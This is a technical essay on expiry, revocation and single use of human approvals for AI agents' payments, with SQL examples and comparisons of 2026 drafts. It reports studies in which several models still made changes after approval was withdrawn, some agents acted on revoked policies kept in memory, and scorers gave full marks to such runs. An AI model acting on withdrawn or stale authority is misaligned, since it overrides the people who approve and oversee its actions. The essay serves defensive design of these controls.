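Expiry became a more pressing question in 2026, when companies began selling face scans as proof that a person had approved an agent's action. In September, iProov, which sells identity checks based on face recognition, published the experimental Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS). A system following HAPS pauses the agent, shows a person the exact action the agent is about to take, and obtains evidence that a live human approved that action. The receiving organization checks this evidence before allowing the action. Biometric Update's *iProov brings liveness proof to AI agent authorization with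 HAPS implementation* reports that iProov later launched a commercial service based on the specification. In October, Oracle announced plans to let companies require an authorized employee to pass a biometric check before an agent performs sensitive operations.

Tsipursky welcomed both developments but called for an explicit time limit. A face scan shows who was there at one moment, and an approval for one payment shouldn't carry over to a later one just because both fall within the same login session. Another contributor agreed in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, which describes an agent whose permission to file one access request lapses if unused. Gervais adds that product teams should test whether their systems refuse an expired approval.

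Yossif (2026), in *PSEA Token Profile*, draws the same distinction for approvals signed on a phone or smartcard. A login session shows that somebody presented valid credentials at some point, whereas a risky action needs evidence that an authorized person is approving it now. Stronger proof of identity doesn't make that evidence last longer, because the supplier can cancel the invoice just as easily after a face scan as after a click.

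### More prompts and less careful reading

Short windows make people answer approval requests more often, and a manager who sees the same $500 invoice for the fourth time is unlikely to read it closely. Suppose the delay between approval and payment averages ten minutes and follows the same random distribution as the changes in the model. A five-minute window would then expire before 61% of payments, and the agent would need about 2.5 approvals for each payment it completed. It would need about 1.3 with a fifteen-minute window and more than ten with a 60-second window.

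Coding agents offer some evidence of how people treat frequent requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Most of those prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people weren't reading them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, which suggests that they read some kinds of request more carefully.

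Anthropic also had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These figures come from a company that was explaining why it had replaced most prompts with an automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a manager who approves payments. But the fall from 17% to 5% is large, and it fits Amazon's warning that sending every agent action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals.

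The formula can account for this if c includes the attention that a prompt uses up as well as the two minutes. The share of refusals fell by 12 percentage points over roughly 50 prompts, or about 0.24 points per prompt. If one later request that day hides a $1,000 mistake, each extra prompt makes the manager that much less likely to catch it, which costs $2.40 on average. Adding this to the original $2 lengthens the window for a $500 loss from 5.8 to about 12.7 minutes. The calculation is crude because it assumes that every prompt does equal damage and that the prompts caused the decline.

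The chance that the manager notices a change matters even more. If the manager caught only 13.6% of stale payments, the window for a $500 loss would grow from 5.8 to 43 minutes, and at 5% it would be two hours. Nobody has measured how often managers notice a cancelled invoice, so these figures only illustrate how strongly the result depends on careful reading. They also weaken the case for relying on asking the manager again at all.

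The company can often shorten the delay instead of lengthening the window. Before asking the manager, the agent can collect the documents and check the account balance and that the payment service is available. If it can then pay within seconds of the answer, it will rarely have to ask again, even with a 60-second window.

### Whose clock decides

An expiry time such as 10:01:00 means little until the company decides which clock to check it against. The agent's clock is a poor choice, because a faulty or compromised agent could keep using an expired approval. Gervais assigns the check to the service that carries out the action, which should be enforcing approvals anyway.

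A machine other than the enforcement point, such as the manager's phone, often sets the expiry time. Suppose the phone's clock is right and the enforcement point's clock is 40 seconds slow. An approval given at 10:00:00 for one minute then works until 10:01:40. If the enforcement point's clock is 40 seconds fast, the approval works for only 20 seconds and the manager may have to answer again. Gray and Cheriton found the same imbalance with leases, where a clock error that ends a lease early causes some extra messages, but one that extends it can lead to the use of outdated data.

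To deal with this, they subtracted the delivery time and an allowance for clock differences from the lease. A 60-second approval that takes three seconds to arrive, with a five-second allowance, would be usable for 52 seconds. The 3.5-second window from the model would disappear. Adding the allowance instead would make every approval last longer than the manager or the policy intended, though developers may be tempted to do it so that the system never refuses a valid approval.

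Thallapelly's draft allows five seconds of clock difference in only one check, where the enforcement point refuses an approval whose time of issue is more than five seconds in the future. This check only delays an approval from a phone whose clock is fast. If the phone dates both the issue and the expiry an hour ahead, the enforcement point refuses the approval now but accepts it an hour later, when the times look normal. In Yossif's format, the enforcement point can send the phone a fresh nonce that the approval must contain, as with a WebAuthn challenge. If the enforcement point also records when it sent the nonce and when the answer came back, it can avoid this problem by measuring both time limits on its own clock.

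Clock differences also affect how long servers must keep consumption records. If one server deletes the record of a used approval as soon as the approval expires, another server with a slower clock may accept the approval again because the record is gone. The HARP draft therefore requires the enforcement point to keep these records until the expiry plus an allowance for clock differences. It recommends keeping them for at least ten minutes, even when the approval is valid for less time.

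An approval can outlast its intended window when an agent pauses for days. If the runtime saves the window as a countdown with the rest of the run, the countdown stops while the server is off, so an approval with ten minutes left on Monday would still have ten minutes left on Thursday. Storing the expiry as a date and time avoids this. Thallapelly's format counts seconds from a fixed date, so time zones and daylight saving don't affect it either.

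### Expiry during a long action

A payment can begin before its approval expires and finish afterwards. For example, the enforcement point might check the approval at 10:14:59, and the bank might receive the order at 10:15:02, just after the expiry. Stopping a payment halfway could leave the company unsure whether the money had moved, so the expiry should limit when an action can start, and the last check should come immediately before the step that the company can't undo. Anything slow, such as preparing a file or waiting for a free connection, should happen before that check. Some banks may take an order on Friday evening and move the money on Monday, in which case the expiry has to apply to the order, not the transfer.

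Expiry is harder to handle for a batch of actions. Suppose the manager approves 200 payments at 10:00 with a fifteen-minute window, and the agent needs half an hour to make them. If the enforcement point checks only at the start, the last payment goes out at 10:30 on an approval that expired at 10:15. If it checks before each payment, the agent stops at 10:15 with roughly 100 suppliers still unpaid.

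An agent can usually stop halfway through a set of supplier payments, because each payment is independent and the manager can approve the rest again. When the steps depend on one another, stopping halfway can be worse than finishing late, as when an agent moves customer records from one database to another and deletes the originals. The approval for such an action needs both a start deadline and a finish deadline, such as "start by 10:15 and finish by 10:45", and the agent should make sure it can finish or safely undo the work before it starts.

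## Changes that make an approval wrong before it expires

A manager approves a $500 payment to a supplier at 10:00, and the approval is valid until 10:15. At 10:02 the supplier cancels the invoice, or somebody changes the supplier's bank details in the company's records. The agent pays at 10:03. The approval has not expired or been used before, and its signature is valid, but the manager would no longer give it.

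An enforcement point that compares the payment with the approval can detect the changed account but not the cancelled invoice, because cancelling the invoice doesn't change the payment.

### Stale consent and EffectGuard

*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a workshop paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, uses the term "stale consent" for an approved call that does something different from what the person approved. This can happen because many tools fill in some details only when they run. An email to "the finance team" goes to whoever is on the list when it is sent, and a call to delete inactive customers deletes whichever customers match the search when it runs. If a call leaves out the currency, the tool uses a default that somebody may have changed since the approval.

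The paper proposes EffectGuard, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. It first does a dry run to work out what an action would do, then asks a person to approve that result. Just before execution, it repeats the dry run and lets the action proceed only if the new result falls within what the person approved. Under such a rule, an approval to delete 40 customers would still work if only 38 of them now matched the search, but not if a new customer also matched.

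In tests across four controlled environments with changeable data and four tool interface designs, approvals of a tool, session or set of arguments let through unsafe effects in 7.8% of the 1,377 proposals. EffectGuard stopped all of these effects and blocked no harmless action.

Another defence, locking each approval to a snapshot of the data, also stopped every unsafe effect but blocked harmless actions. A further defence asked people to approve the resolved arguments, such as an actual account number in place of "the account on file", but this was possible in only 49.0% of cases. Even then, some unsafe effects got through when the tool filled in a default or followed a reference that could change.

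A company can't use the 7.8% to predict how often this will happen to its own agents, because in a controlled environment the researchers decide which data can change between approval and execution. The rate also depends on the tools, since interfaces that accept changeable references produced substantially more opportunities for stale consent than interfaces that require concrete values. A company could measure its own rate by recording what each call would have done at approval and comparing this with what it did at execution.

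A dry run may also miss side effects. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an application approves changing an invoice's status to "paid", and a database rule adds a notification that nobody approved. Their system, EffectMatch, makes the update provisionally, compares every resulting change with the approved ones, and undoes them all if they differ. Across 39 combinations of business task and injected fault, each run three times, it rejected every mismatch. But a company can't send a bank transfer provisionally, so after an outside payment EffectMatch can only report a mismatch and stop the later steps.

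### What should void an approval

To stop the payment of the cancelled invoice, the enforcement point also has to check the facts behind the approval. For the $500 payment, these changes should make it refuse and ask again:

| What changed | Example | What the enforcement point checks |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The supplier's account number changes | The account on file against the one the manager saw |
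| Amount | The supplier corrects the invoice to $480 | The current invoice against the approved amount |
| Evidence shown | The supplier cancels the invoice | The status and version of the documents the manager saw |
| Policy | The company starts requiring two approvers above $400 | The rules now in force |
| Approver's authority | The manager loses the right to approve payments | The manager's current permissions |
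| Instruction to stop | The finance director freezes payments to the supplier | Any hold on the payment, the supplier or the agent |

Tsipursky would void an approval after a material change to the supplier, destination, total value or payment instructions. IETF's *Tool-Dispatch Finality* (2026), an Internet-Draft about the last check before a tool runs, extends this list to changes in company policy and in how many times agents have passed the task on.

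*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security flaws that the makers of three commercial agent products had since fixed. In five of them, an approval stayed valid after something changed. OpenClaw, an agent that runs commands on a user's computer, could execute an approved script after somebody had rewritten it. It could also carry out a queued action after the owner had tightened the policy. In Cursor, a coding tool, an approved entry for an outside server stayed approved after somebody edited the command behind it. Thirteen of the 17 flaws come from OpenClaw, so the collection can't be used to estimate a general failure rate.

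The enforcement point needs to check these facts together. In *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, Shu (2026) used a program to alter the circumstances of 10,302 proposed actions after authorization. Of these, 4,403 became invalid and 5,899 stayed valid. A system that checked only at authorization let through all the invalid actions. One that compared only the action let through 60.5% of them, and one that compared only the surrounding state and authority let through 39.0%. Shu's full check stopped every invalid action and allowed every valid one.

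Shu's full check did less well on a set of attacks that other researchers had written, letting through 25% of the invalid effects. Some of those attacks depended on facts that the check didn't examine, such as where a piece of data had come from. An enforcement point can't catch problems with facts that aren't on its list, and a company's own list will probably have gaps too.

Checking each fact separately can fail even if the list is complete. Santos-Grueiro gives a case that can be applied to the invoice. One manager approves version 7. The supplier then issues version 8, which a second manager approves and later rejects. If the enforcement point checks separately for a valid approval and for any approval of the current version, the first manager's approval satisfies one check and the second manager's satisfies the other. Both checks pass, although no remaining approval covers version 8.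 The enforcement point has to find a single approval that meets every condition. Santos-Grueiro saw this failure only in constructed cases.

A check can also be too strict. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, changing a field the agent had never read voided an approval, because the approval was tied to the version of the whole record. When a model submitted two approved changes to the same record together, the first raised the version number and so voided the approval for the second. A company with such a rule would have to ask the manager again after somebody corrected the supplier's phone number. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy, instead uses a revision number for the state the authorization depends on. For the invoice, that would include the account, amount, status and any hold, but not the phone number.

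Changes in the manager's authority are harder to judge. If the manager moves to another department at 10:05, the approval was proper when given, and the move doesn't make the invoice any less correct. But the company may instead have removed the manager's rights because somebody else was using the account. The enforcement point usually can't distinguish these cases, so refusing the payment is the safer default, and a colleague can approve it again.

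### Changes that software can't see

Some changes never reach the company's records. The goods may arrive damaged and sit in the warehouse before anybody logs the problem, or the supplier may mention on the phone that the invoice was a mistake. The enforcement point can't check a fact that isn't recorded. If nobody steps in, expiry is the only protection, so the formula for the validity window should count these changes in particular.

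A company can make more of these changes visible by letting warehouse staff and accountants put a hold on a supplier or an invoice. The enforcement point checks for holds before every payment, so the person who discovers the damaged goods doesn't need to know that an approval exists. Tsipursky also recommends simulations in which an agent quietly changes a material term after presenting a purchase, to test whether employees notice and whether the system voids the approval.

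The agent might see the supplier's email before anyone else does, but it won't reliably act on it. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks with an explicit instruction to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held, then withdrew the approval or altered a condition partway through. Without notice, GPT-5.6 Sol still completed 25 of 36 such tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30. With a plain notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed one and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed none. The small model Qwen2.5-7B still completed 15, mostly because it had submitted the change before the notice could arrive.

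Letting the models look up the current status helped only those that did so. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs and made two unauthorized changes, while Sonnet checked in 12 runs and made 22. A company should therefore notify the agent when the status changes rather than rely on it to check.

Ordinary performance tests can miss agents that act after permission is withdrawn. In three customer service tasks, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the agent's first change to the database. Four of the five models still made the change in every run, and the official scoring program gave them full marks because it checked only the final contents of the database.

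*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) includes the reuse of stale approvals among 22 kinds of attack on agents. Across all 22, GPT-5.6 Sol had an unsafe completion rate of 2%, compared with 58% for Mistral Large 3. The results are preliminary and don't isolate stale approvals, but the gap suggests that a company could lose much of its protection by switching models.

### How a withdrawal takes effect

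When the manager learns of the cancellation at 10:02, the obvious response is to withdraw the approval. The withdrawal has to reach every copy of the permission and every piece of work that started under it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, sets out a procedure that would work as follows for the invoice:

1. The manager withdraws the approval, and the approval service records this.
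2. The service marks everything derived from the approval as invalid, including tokens and permissions held by helper agents, and notifies the running agents.
3. The agent runtime starts no new work under the approval. It cancels or contains work in progress and reports any helper it can't reach.
4. The service revokes credentials at outside companies, such as the bank, where they support this.
5. The service logs the time of the withdrawal, how long it took to spread, what the agents had already done and what could still go wrong.
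6. If the withdrawal takes longer than a limit set in advance, a person takes over.

The second step has to cover helpers that aren't running. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a system for controlling delegated agent work, blocks an action if any permission above it in the chain has been revoked, even when the helper's own permission still looks valid. Otherwise a helper could resume and make the $500 payment in its queue after the main agent's task had been cancelled.

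Stopping the agent isn't enough to stop a payment that is already queued. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a shutdown in which the controller receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the original token and detects that the agent's process has ended. All three observations are correct, but the payment can still go out because a remote queue has already accepted a message that another worker can act on.

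Zhu and Wang's remedy has two parts. A central record first ends the old authority, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each service that carries out actions then installs a "fence", a rule that refuses anything relying on the old authority. In their tests, late actions still went through in two runs with only a cancellation and in one where the central record had changed but the service had no fence. With both parts in place, the service refused the late action, including after a restart and when an outdated process tried again. The tests were small simulations without outside providers.

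A payment can go through after the central record changes but before the fence is in place, so the manager's screen shouldn't show success as soon as the manager clicks "withdraw". Zhu and Wang use three results: the old authority can no longer cause an action, it still can, or it's unknown whether it can. If the bank doesn't answer, the result stays unknown, even after a timeout.

A withdrawal may also stop less than the manager wants. Zhu and Wang deliberately preserve independently authorized work. If a second manager has separately approved the $500 payment, withdrawing the first approval leaves the second one valid, and the agent can still pay. A manager who wants nobody to pay the invoice should put a hold on it instead.

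Agents may also keep old permissions in memory, the notes they save and search in later sessions. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five major memory systems and found that none reliably withheld policies marked as revoked. Some agents then took unsafe actions, even when the prompt explicitly prohibited those actions. A withdrawal therefore has to reach the enforcement point, because recording it in the agent's memory may not stop the agent from acting on the old permission.

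### The race between withdrawal and payment

Suppose the enforcement point checks the approval at 10:02:10.0 and finds it valid. The manager withdraws the approval at 10:02:10.1, and the payment order goes out at 10:02:10.2. The company has paid on a withdrawn approval even though every component worked correctly.

Checking again just before the payment shortens the gap but doesn't close it. Sample code in the slides from UT Austin calls `verify_unchanged` after the person approves, which helps but still leaves a moment between the check and the action. Santos-Grueiro tested this with an approval service and a separate service that made the changes. Rechecking both stopped every change whose approval had already been withdrawn, but none whose approval was withdrawn between the recheck and the change.

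Many agents don't check again after approval. According to Santos-Grueiro, the OpenHands coding toolkit and the approval step in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, both carry out approved calls without rereading the approval or any outside facts. In LangChain, the model doesn't run between the approval and the action, so it can't react if the approval is withdrawn.

The race disappears if the payment and the withdrawal have to change the same record. The approval starts with the status "open". To pay, the enforcement point must change "open" to "used", and to withdraw, the manager's application must change "open" to "revoked". The database makes these changes one at a time, so the second request fails because the approval is no longer open. A withdrawal that comes first therefore blocks the payment. If the payment comes first, the application can show the manager a message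 that it is too late to withdraw and that the company should contact the bank.

Two separate timestamped records can't settle whether a payment went out before its approval was withdrawn, because their clocks may differ. If the payment service's clock were 40 seconds slow, its log would show 10:01:40 for a payment that went out at 10:02:20, after the withdrawal. The money would also have left before anyone compared the logs.

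Delaying the payment also gives the manager more time to withdraw approval. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a $50,000 trade on a blockchain, a shared ledger that adds transactions in blocks. The trade can't execute until 64 blocks after the agent submits it, and withdrawing permission takes about 20 blocks to become final, so the owner has about 44 blocks to act. A withdrawal after five blocks becomes final at block 25 and stops the trade, but one at block 50 becomes final at block 70, six blocks too late.

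A company could hold each approved payment for ten minutes to give the manager time to notice a mistake. But the supplier might cancel the invoice during those ten minutes, so the enforcement point has to make its final check after the delay.

### Recalling a signed approval

Signed approvals are harder to withdraw. When the manager's phone signs an approval that contains the payment details and the expiry, the payment service can verify it with a public key without contacting anybody, even if the approval service is down. But this also means the payment service isn't notified if the manager withdraws the approval, and the manager can't delete copies that the agent has already sent elsewhere. The signature remains valid until the approval expires.

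The company can give such approvals a very short life, as Thallapelly does in place of revocation, or make the payment service check a central record before every payment. The central check lets the manager withdraw an approval at any time, but payments have to stop when the record is unavailable. If the payment service went ahead without an answer, anybody who could block the connection could keep a withdrawal from taking effect.

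Santos-Grueiro combines the two for cases where different services control approvals and payments. The approval stays in the approval service, where the manager can withdraw it. When the agent is ready to pay, the approval service checks the approval and issues a reservation, which is a signed, single-use permission for that exact payment that expires very soon. The payment service accepts the reservation and makes the payment in a single step.

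A withdrawal after the reservation has been issued still comes too late, but the reservation soon expires. If it lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the payment service can accept it no later than τ + 2ε seconds after issue. With a reservation of 0.3 seconds and clocks accurate to 0.01 seconds, that is 0.32 seconds. In Santos-Grueiro's cloud tests, with 16 workers changing separate records, at least 99.69% of requests succeeded within a 0.3-second limit, and about 96% within a 0.1-second limit.

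The agent could then have fifteen minutes to use the approval, and the manager could withdraw it until a fraction of a second before the payment. This only works if the payment service accepts the reservation and refuses the original signed approval. If it accepts both, the agent can still pay with the signed approval, which nobody can withdraw.

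## Recording that an approval has been used

A signature and an expiry can't stop an approval from being used twice within its validity window. Suppose a manager approves a $500 payment at 10:00 with a fifteen-minute window, and the agent pays at 10:03. If another copy of the approval arrives at 10:04, its signature is still valid, it has eleven minutes left, and the payment matches it. If the accounting system hasn't yet marked the invoice as paid, the approval also passes the check against current facts. The enforcement point can detect the second use only by keeping a consumption record outside the approval.

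### From approved to consumed in one step

The simplest consumption record is a status in a database. Each approval has an entry with its identifier, the payment details, the expiry and a status, which becomes "approved" when the manager agrees. Before it pays, the enforcement point does the following:

1. It verifies the signature.
2. It checks that the approval has not expired.
3. It compares the payment with the one the manager approved, and checks the facts behind it.
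4. It changes the status from "approved" to "consumed", in one step that works only if the status is still "approved".
5. It counts the entries that this step changed, and pays only if the count is exactly one.

In SQL, the usual language for databases, the fourth step could look like this:

```sql
UPDATE approvals
SET status = 'consumed', consumed_by = 'attempt-81'
WHERE id = 'A17'
  AND status = 'approved'
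  AND expires_at > CURRENT_TIMESTAMP;
```

The command contains both the condition and the change, and the database allows no other change to that entry between them. The command also checks the expiry again, in case the approval ran out during the earlier checks. A count of zero means that the approval has been used or withdrawn, has expired, or never existed. The enforcement point refuses the payment in all of these cases. A count above one means that several approvals share an identifier, which is a fault that a person should investigate.

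The database must permanently mark the approval as used before the enforcement point contacts the bank. Otherwise the database could undo an unfinished change after the money had left, and the approval would be usable again. If the system crashes after the save but before the payment, the approval is used but the supplier is unpaid. The rules on retries should handle this case.

An error from the database has to stop the payment as well. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record from the documentation of a web publishing system, describes an agent feature that continued after such errors. The function that recorded a person's approval caught every error, logged a warning and returned nothing. The code that called it then executed the action, so an agent could carry out a destructive step with no record of who had approved it. That record was for auditing, but if the code that records an approval's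 use made the same mistake, the approval could be used again.

If the database's reply is lost, the worker can't determine whether its change went through. Rereading the status doesn't help, because another worker may have set it to "consumed". In the example, each attempt therefore writes its own random label to the `consumed_by` field, and a worker that finds its own label there holds the approval.

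The agent must not be able to write to this database, or it could change "consumed" back to "approved".

The enforcement point records an approval's nonce only after every other check has passed, so that an altered copy can't use up the approval. Thallapelly explains what could happen if it recorded the nonce on receipt. An attacker who observed an approval in transit could change one character and submit the result. The signature check would fail, but the nonce would already be recorded as used, so the enforcement point would reject the genuine approval when it arrived.

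Thallapelly's draft has the opposite rule for registering a new phone. The server sends a random challenge and uses it up at the first attempt, even if that attempt fails. The server can easily send another challenge, but getting a new approval means interrupting the manager again.

### Two workers and one approval

The fourth step may look like an elaborate way to read a status and then update it. The difference appears when two workers load the same approved payment, as they might after a queue delivers a message twice. In this example, both read the status before either changes it:

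| Time | Worker A | Worker B | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:03:00.00 | Reads "approved" | | approved |
| 10:03:00.01 | | Reads "approved" | approved |
| 10:03:00.02 | Writes "consumed" | | consumed |
| 10:03:00.03 | | Writes "consumed" | consumed |
| 10:03:00.10 | Pays $500 | | consumed |
| 10:03:00.11 | | Pays $500 | consumed |

The company has paid $1,000, and the entry looks exactly as it would after a single payment.

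With the conditional command, both workers try to change the database entry from "approved" to "consumed". The database handles worker A's request and makes worker B wait. It then tests worker B's condition against the updated entry, finds "consumed" and changes nothing. Worker A receives a count of one changed entry and pays, while worker B receives a count of zero and stops. If worker B's request arrives first, worker B pays instead, and the total is still $500. In stricter settings, some databases return an error to the slower worker, which has to treat it as a refusal.

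Ordinary testing can easily miss the faulty version. In the table, 20 milliseconds pass between worker A's read and its write. If a duplicate arrives at a random moment within a second of the original, it has a 2% chance of falling into that gap. A developer who sends a duplicate this way in ten separate tests has about an 82% chance of seeing no double payment. A better test submits the same approval from many workers at once and checks that exactly one pays.

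### Remembering nonces or counting

The status works well when the company creates an entry before the manager answers. But a payment service that receives a signed approval from the manager's phone may have no entry for it. The service can instead store the nonces it has accepted in a database table that rejects duplicates. To use an approval, the service tries to add the approval's nonce and pays only if the database accepts it. Checking for the nonce first and adding it later would bring back the race between the two workers.

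The set doesn't have to grow forever, because the expiry check rejects old approvals without any help from it. The service can delete a nonce once no server would still accept the approval. Suppose approvals last ten minutes and each server's clock may be wrong by up to 30 seconds in either direction. Two servers can then disagree by 60 seconds, so the set must keep each nonce for up to 600 + 60 = 660 seconds after the approval was given. A payment provider that accepts 10 approvals a second needs at most

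10 × 660 = 6,600 entries

With 16 bytes for each nonce and 8 for its expiry, the record of past uses takes up about 158 kilobytes, before the database's own overhead. If approvals never expired, the provider would have to keep every nonce permanently, adding about 315 million a year. Expiry therefore keeps the record small enough to fit in fast memory.

A restart may erase a set of used approvals kept in fast memory, and the service would then accept every unexpired approval, including those already used. The service therefore needs to store the set on disk or refuse all approvals issued before the restart. Keeping a status for each approval is safer, because a missing entry leads to a count of zero and a refusal. Neither method is safe if somebody restores last night's backup, which may not show that the agent has used some approvals since.

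Ethereum, a blockchain for payments in its own currency, needs much less memory because it stores only one counter per account, however many payments the account has made. The counter starts at zero, and its value is called a nonce, although anybody can predict it. Each payment must contain the current value, and the network adds one to the counter after processing the payment. Once the counter has moved from 7 to 8, a copy of payment 7 no longer works. This protection doesn't depend on a clock and never expires.

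The drawback is that payments must go through in order. Suppose the manager approves payments 7, 8 and 9 to three suppliers, and the supplier in payment 7 cancels the invoice. Payments 8 and 9 must wait until something else uses number 7. On Ethereum, the account's owner can send a harmless replacement with the same number, such as a payment of zero to their own account. A company would need a similar procedure for any approval that expired or that the manager withdrew.

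If the enforcement point instead accepted any number higher than the last one, an agent that made payment 9 first could no longer use approvals 7 and 8. IPsec, a protocol for protecting internet traffic, uses a compromise. The receiver records the highest number so far and which of the numbers just below it have arrived. It accepts each late number within that range once and rejects anything older.

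Numbering approvals also requires coordination between devices. If the manager approves one payment on a phone and another on a laptop, both devices might choose number 10. Random 128-bit nonces don't need this coordination, because two devices will practically never choose the same one.

A status or a set of nonces suits independent supplier payments better than a counter does. A counter makes more sense when the order is part of what the person approved, as with a series of database changes in which each step relies on the one before.

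### Several enforcement points

A company might run its payment service in Dublin and Frankfurt, so that one site can take over if the other fails. If each site keeps its own set of nonces, an agent can present the same approval at both, and the company will pay $500 twice. This can happen even when the atomic step works correctly at each site, because neither has a record of the approval being used at the other.

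Both services could use one shared record. The conditional command then lets only one of them use the approval, as it does for two workers in one building. However, every payment has to wait for a reply from the shared database, and payments stop when that database is unreachable. The company usually keeps a standby copy for such an outage, but this can allow an approval to be used twice. If the main database marks the approval as consumed and fails before sending the change to the standby, the standby takes over with the status still at "approved". To prevent this, the enforcement point must wait until the standby also has the change before it pays.

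The other solution is to name in the approval its audience, the enforcement point that may accept it. If the manager signs an approval for Dublin, Frankfurt refuses it without checking whether Dublin has used it. Each service must compare the audience with a name from its own settings, because a name supplied with the request would prove nothing. If Dublin fails before paying, the manager has to approve the payment again for Frankfurt.

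An approval's audience helps prevent reuse only if all services that accept that audience share one record of used approvals. If two services both accept "payments.example.com" but keep separate records, the agent can use the same approval once at each.

Ethereum had this problem in 2016, when a dispute split the network in two. Ethereum and Ethereum Classic started with the same accounts, balances and counters. Somebody who received a payment on one network could copy it to the other and be paid again without the sender's agreement, because the signature was valid there and the counter often had the right value. A rule change called EIP-155 added a chain identifier (1 for Ethereum, 61 for Ethereum Classic) to the signed data. Each network refuses a payment that contains the other's identifier, and changing the identifier invalidates the signature.

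Under EIP-155, older signatures that had no identifier remained valid, so it protected only senders whose software included one. An enforcement point has the same gap if it accepts approvals that don't name an audience. A company can also cause the same problem as the split by copying its live database to a test system. The copy contains every unused approval, so if the test system can reach the real bank, both systems can make a payment using the same approval.

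### Two Internet-Drafts from 2026

Two proposals describe signed approvals in enough detail to compare their fields: Thallapelly's OASNT and the EMILIA Protocol (EP), which Schrock (2026) presents in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*. Both are individual proposals, not standards. Each has "Standards Track" on its first page, but that label shows only what its author intends. In August 2026, the IETF's entry for Schrock's draft described it as an individual submission and listed no publication stream. Both authors work for companies with an interest in the subject, OmniArx and EMILIA Protocol, Inc.

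The table sets their main fields beside those of Agent Step-Up (ASU), the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built.

| Purpose | OASNT (Thallapelly) | EP (Schrock) | ASU (Kodathala and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the action | `adg`, a hash of the action | `action_hash` | A hash of the stored action |
| Records what the person saw | `dsp`, required | `display_hash`, optional unless policy requires it | No separate field; the gateway builds the display from the stored action |
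| Makes the approval usable once | `jti`, a nonce | `authorization_instance`, shared by all approvers | The approval's identifier |
| Says where it applies | No audience field | `audience`, a web-style address | The session and agent; `aud` if the gateway issues a token |
| Limits the time | `iat` and `exp` | `issued_at` and `expires_at` | Issue and expiry times |

In Thallapelly's procedure, the enforcement point checks for the nonce in the eighth of thirteen steps and records it in the last. The draft doesn't require the two steps to be a single atomic operation. If a developer implements them separately, two workers can both pass the check before either records the nonce. The final step therefore has to fail if the nonce is already recorded.

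OASNT also has an `rqf` field, which ties the approval to one request. It covers the request's method, path, organization, scope and contents, but not the server name, so two payment services with the same path and settings could both accept the same approval. Thallapelly acknowledges that each deployment keeps its own set of nonces and leaves coordination between them to other software. A company could prevent a second service from accepting the approval by including the payment service's name in the payment details. The phone would then display and sign the name, and any other service would calculate a different hash.

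EP gives more attention to payments that need several approvers. Each approver signs a separate record with its own nonce of at least 128 bits. In the July 2026 version of the draft, Schrock used that nonce to mark the approval as consumed. A payment with two approvers has two nonces, and it isn't obvious which one represents the payment.

Separate records also allow a subtler attack. Suppose the company requires both the finance manager and the operations manager to approve a payment. At 10:00 the agent asks both, and only the finance manager agrees. At 10:05 it asks both again. The finance manager has since found a problem, so only the operations manager agrees. Both signatures are valid and unexpired and name the same payment, so the agent could combine them, even though the managers never agreed to the same request.

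The August version adds `authorization_instance`, a random value that is different for each request and that every approver of the request signs. The signatures from 10:00 and 10:05 contain different values, so the enforcement point rejects the combination. The same value then marks the whole approval as used. Schrock requires the payment service, or another component it trusts, to create and register the value, because an agent that could choose the value could reuse it for both requests.

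Schrock added the audience field at about the same time. The July version's summary already listed an audience among the signed details, but the record defined in that version had no such field. The payment service must now compare the audience with its own configured name.

An EP approval ends permanently as committed, denied or expired, and a second attempt to use it must produce a replay error. This holds only among services that share one atomic record. Once the approval is committed, EP produces a signed receipt that an auditor can check offline. The receipt can prove that the managers' keys signed this payment and that the company recorded the approval as used. It can't prove that the payment went out. It also can't prove that no other service accepted the same approval, because that information would be in the other service's records.

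EP also covers authorization servers that exchange an approval for a new permission, called a grant. The server must tie the approval to one grant in an atomic step. If the agent asks again, the server may return the same grant but must not create another.

In the strongest arrangement the draft allows, the system that makes the payment checks the approval itself. In a weaker one, a program between the agent and that system checks it, and anybody who controls the program's code can bypass the check. The weakest arrangement only produces receipts for auditors while the actions run independently, so it doesn't prevent a second payment.

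### Microsoft's protocol and the ASU gateway

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is a free collection of software for controlling agents. One of its design documents, Architecture Decision Record 0030, specifies an approval protocol in which each approval covers one exact action and a failed check stops the action. Kodathala and colleagues ran their attacks against the code and judged it the strongest outside design they tested. The code allowed each approval to be used only once. When they changed an action after approval, the code reported a hash mismatch and blocked the action. A language model's advice couldn't replace a required human decision.

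The toolkit has two limitations. It writes decimal numbers the way the programming language Python does, and three of five sample numbers would have produced a different hash in a checker written in another language. A company would see a valid approval refused, which is annoying but doesn't move money twice. The code also opened 50 approval requests, because the design leaves any limit on their number to the surrounding software. Single use doesn't help a manager who faces 50 requests for the same payment, because each request would produce a new approval.

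ASU keeps most of the approval process away from the agent. When the agent proposes the $500 payment, the gateway stores a full description of it and returns only an identifier. The manager opens a page served directly by the gateway, reads the payment details and confirms with a passkey. The phone signs a challenge made from the hash of the payment, the identifier, a nonce and a field for any standing approval. The gateway checks the signature and marks the payment as approved.

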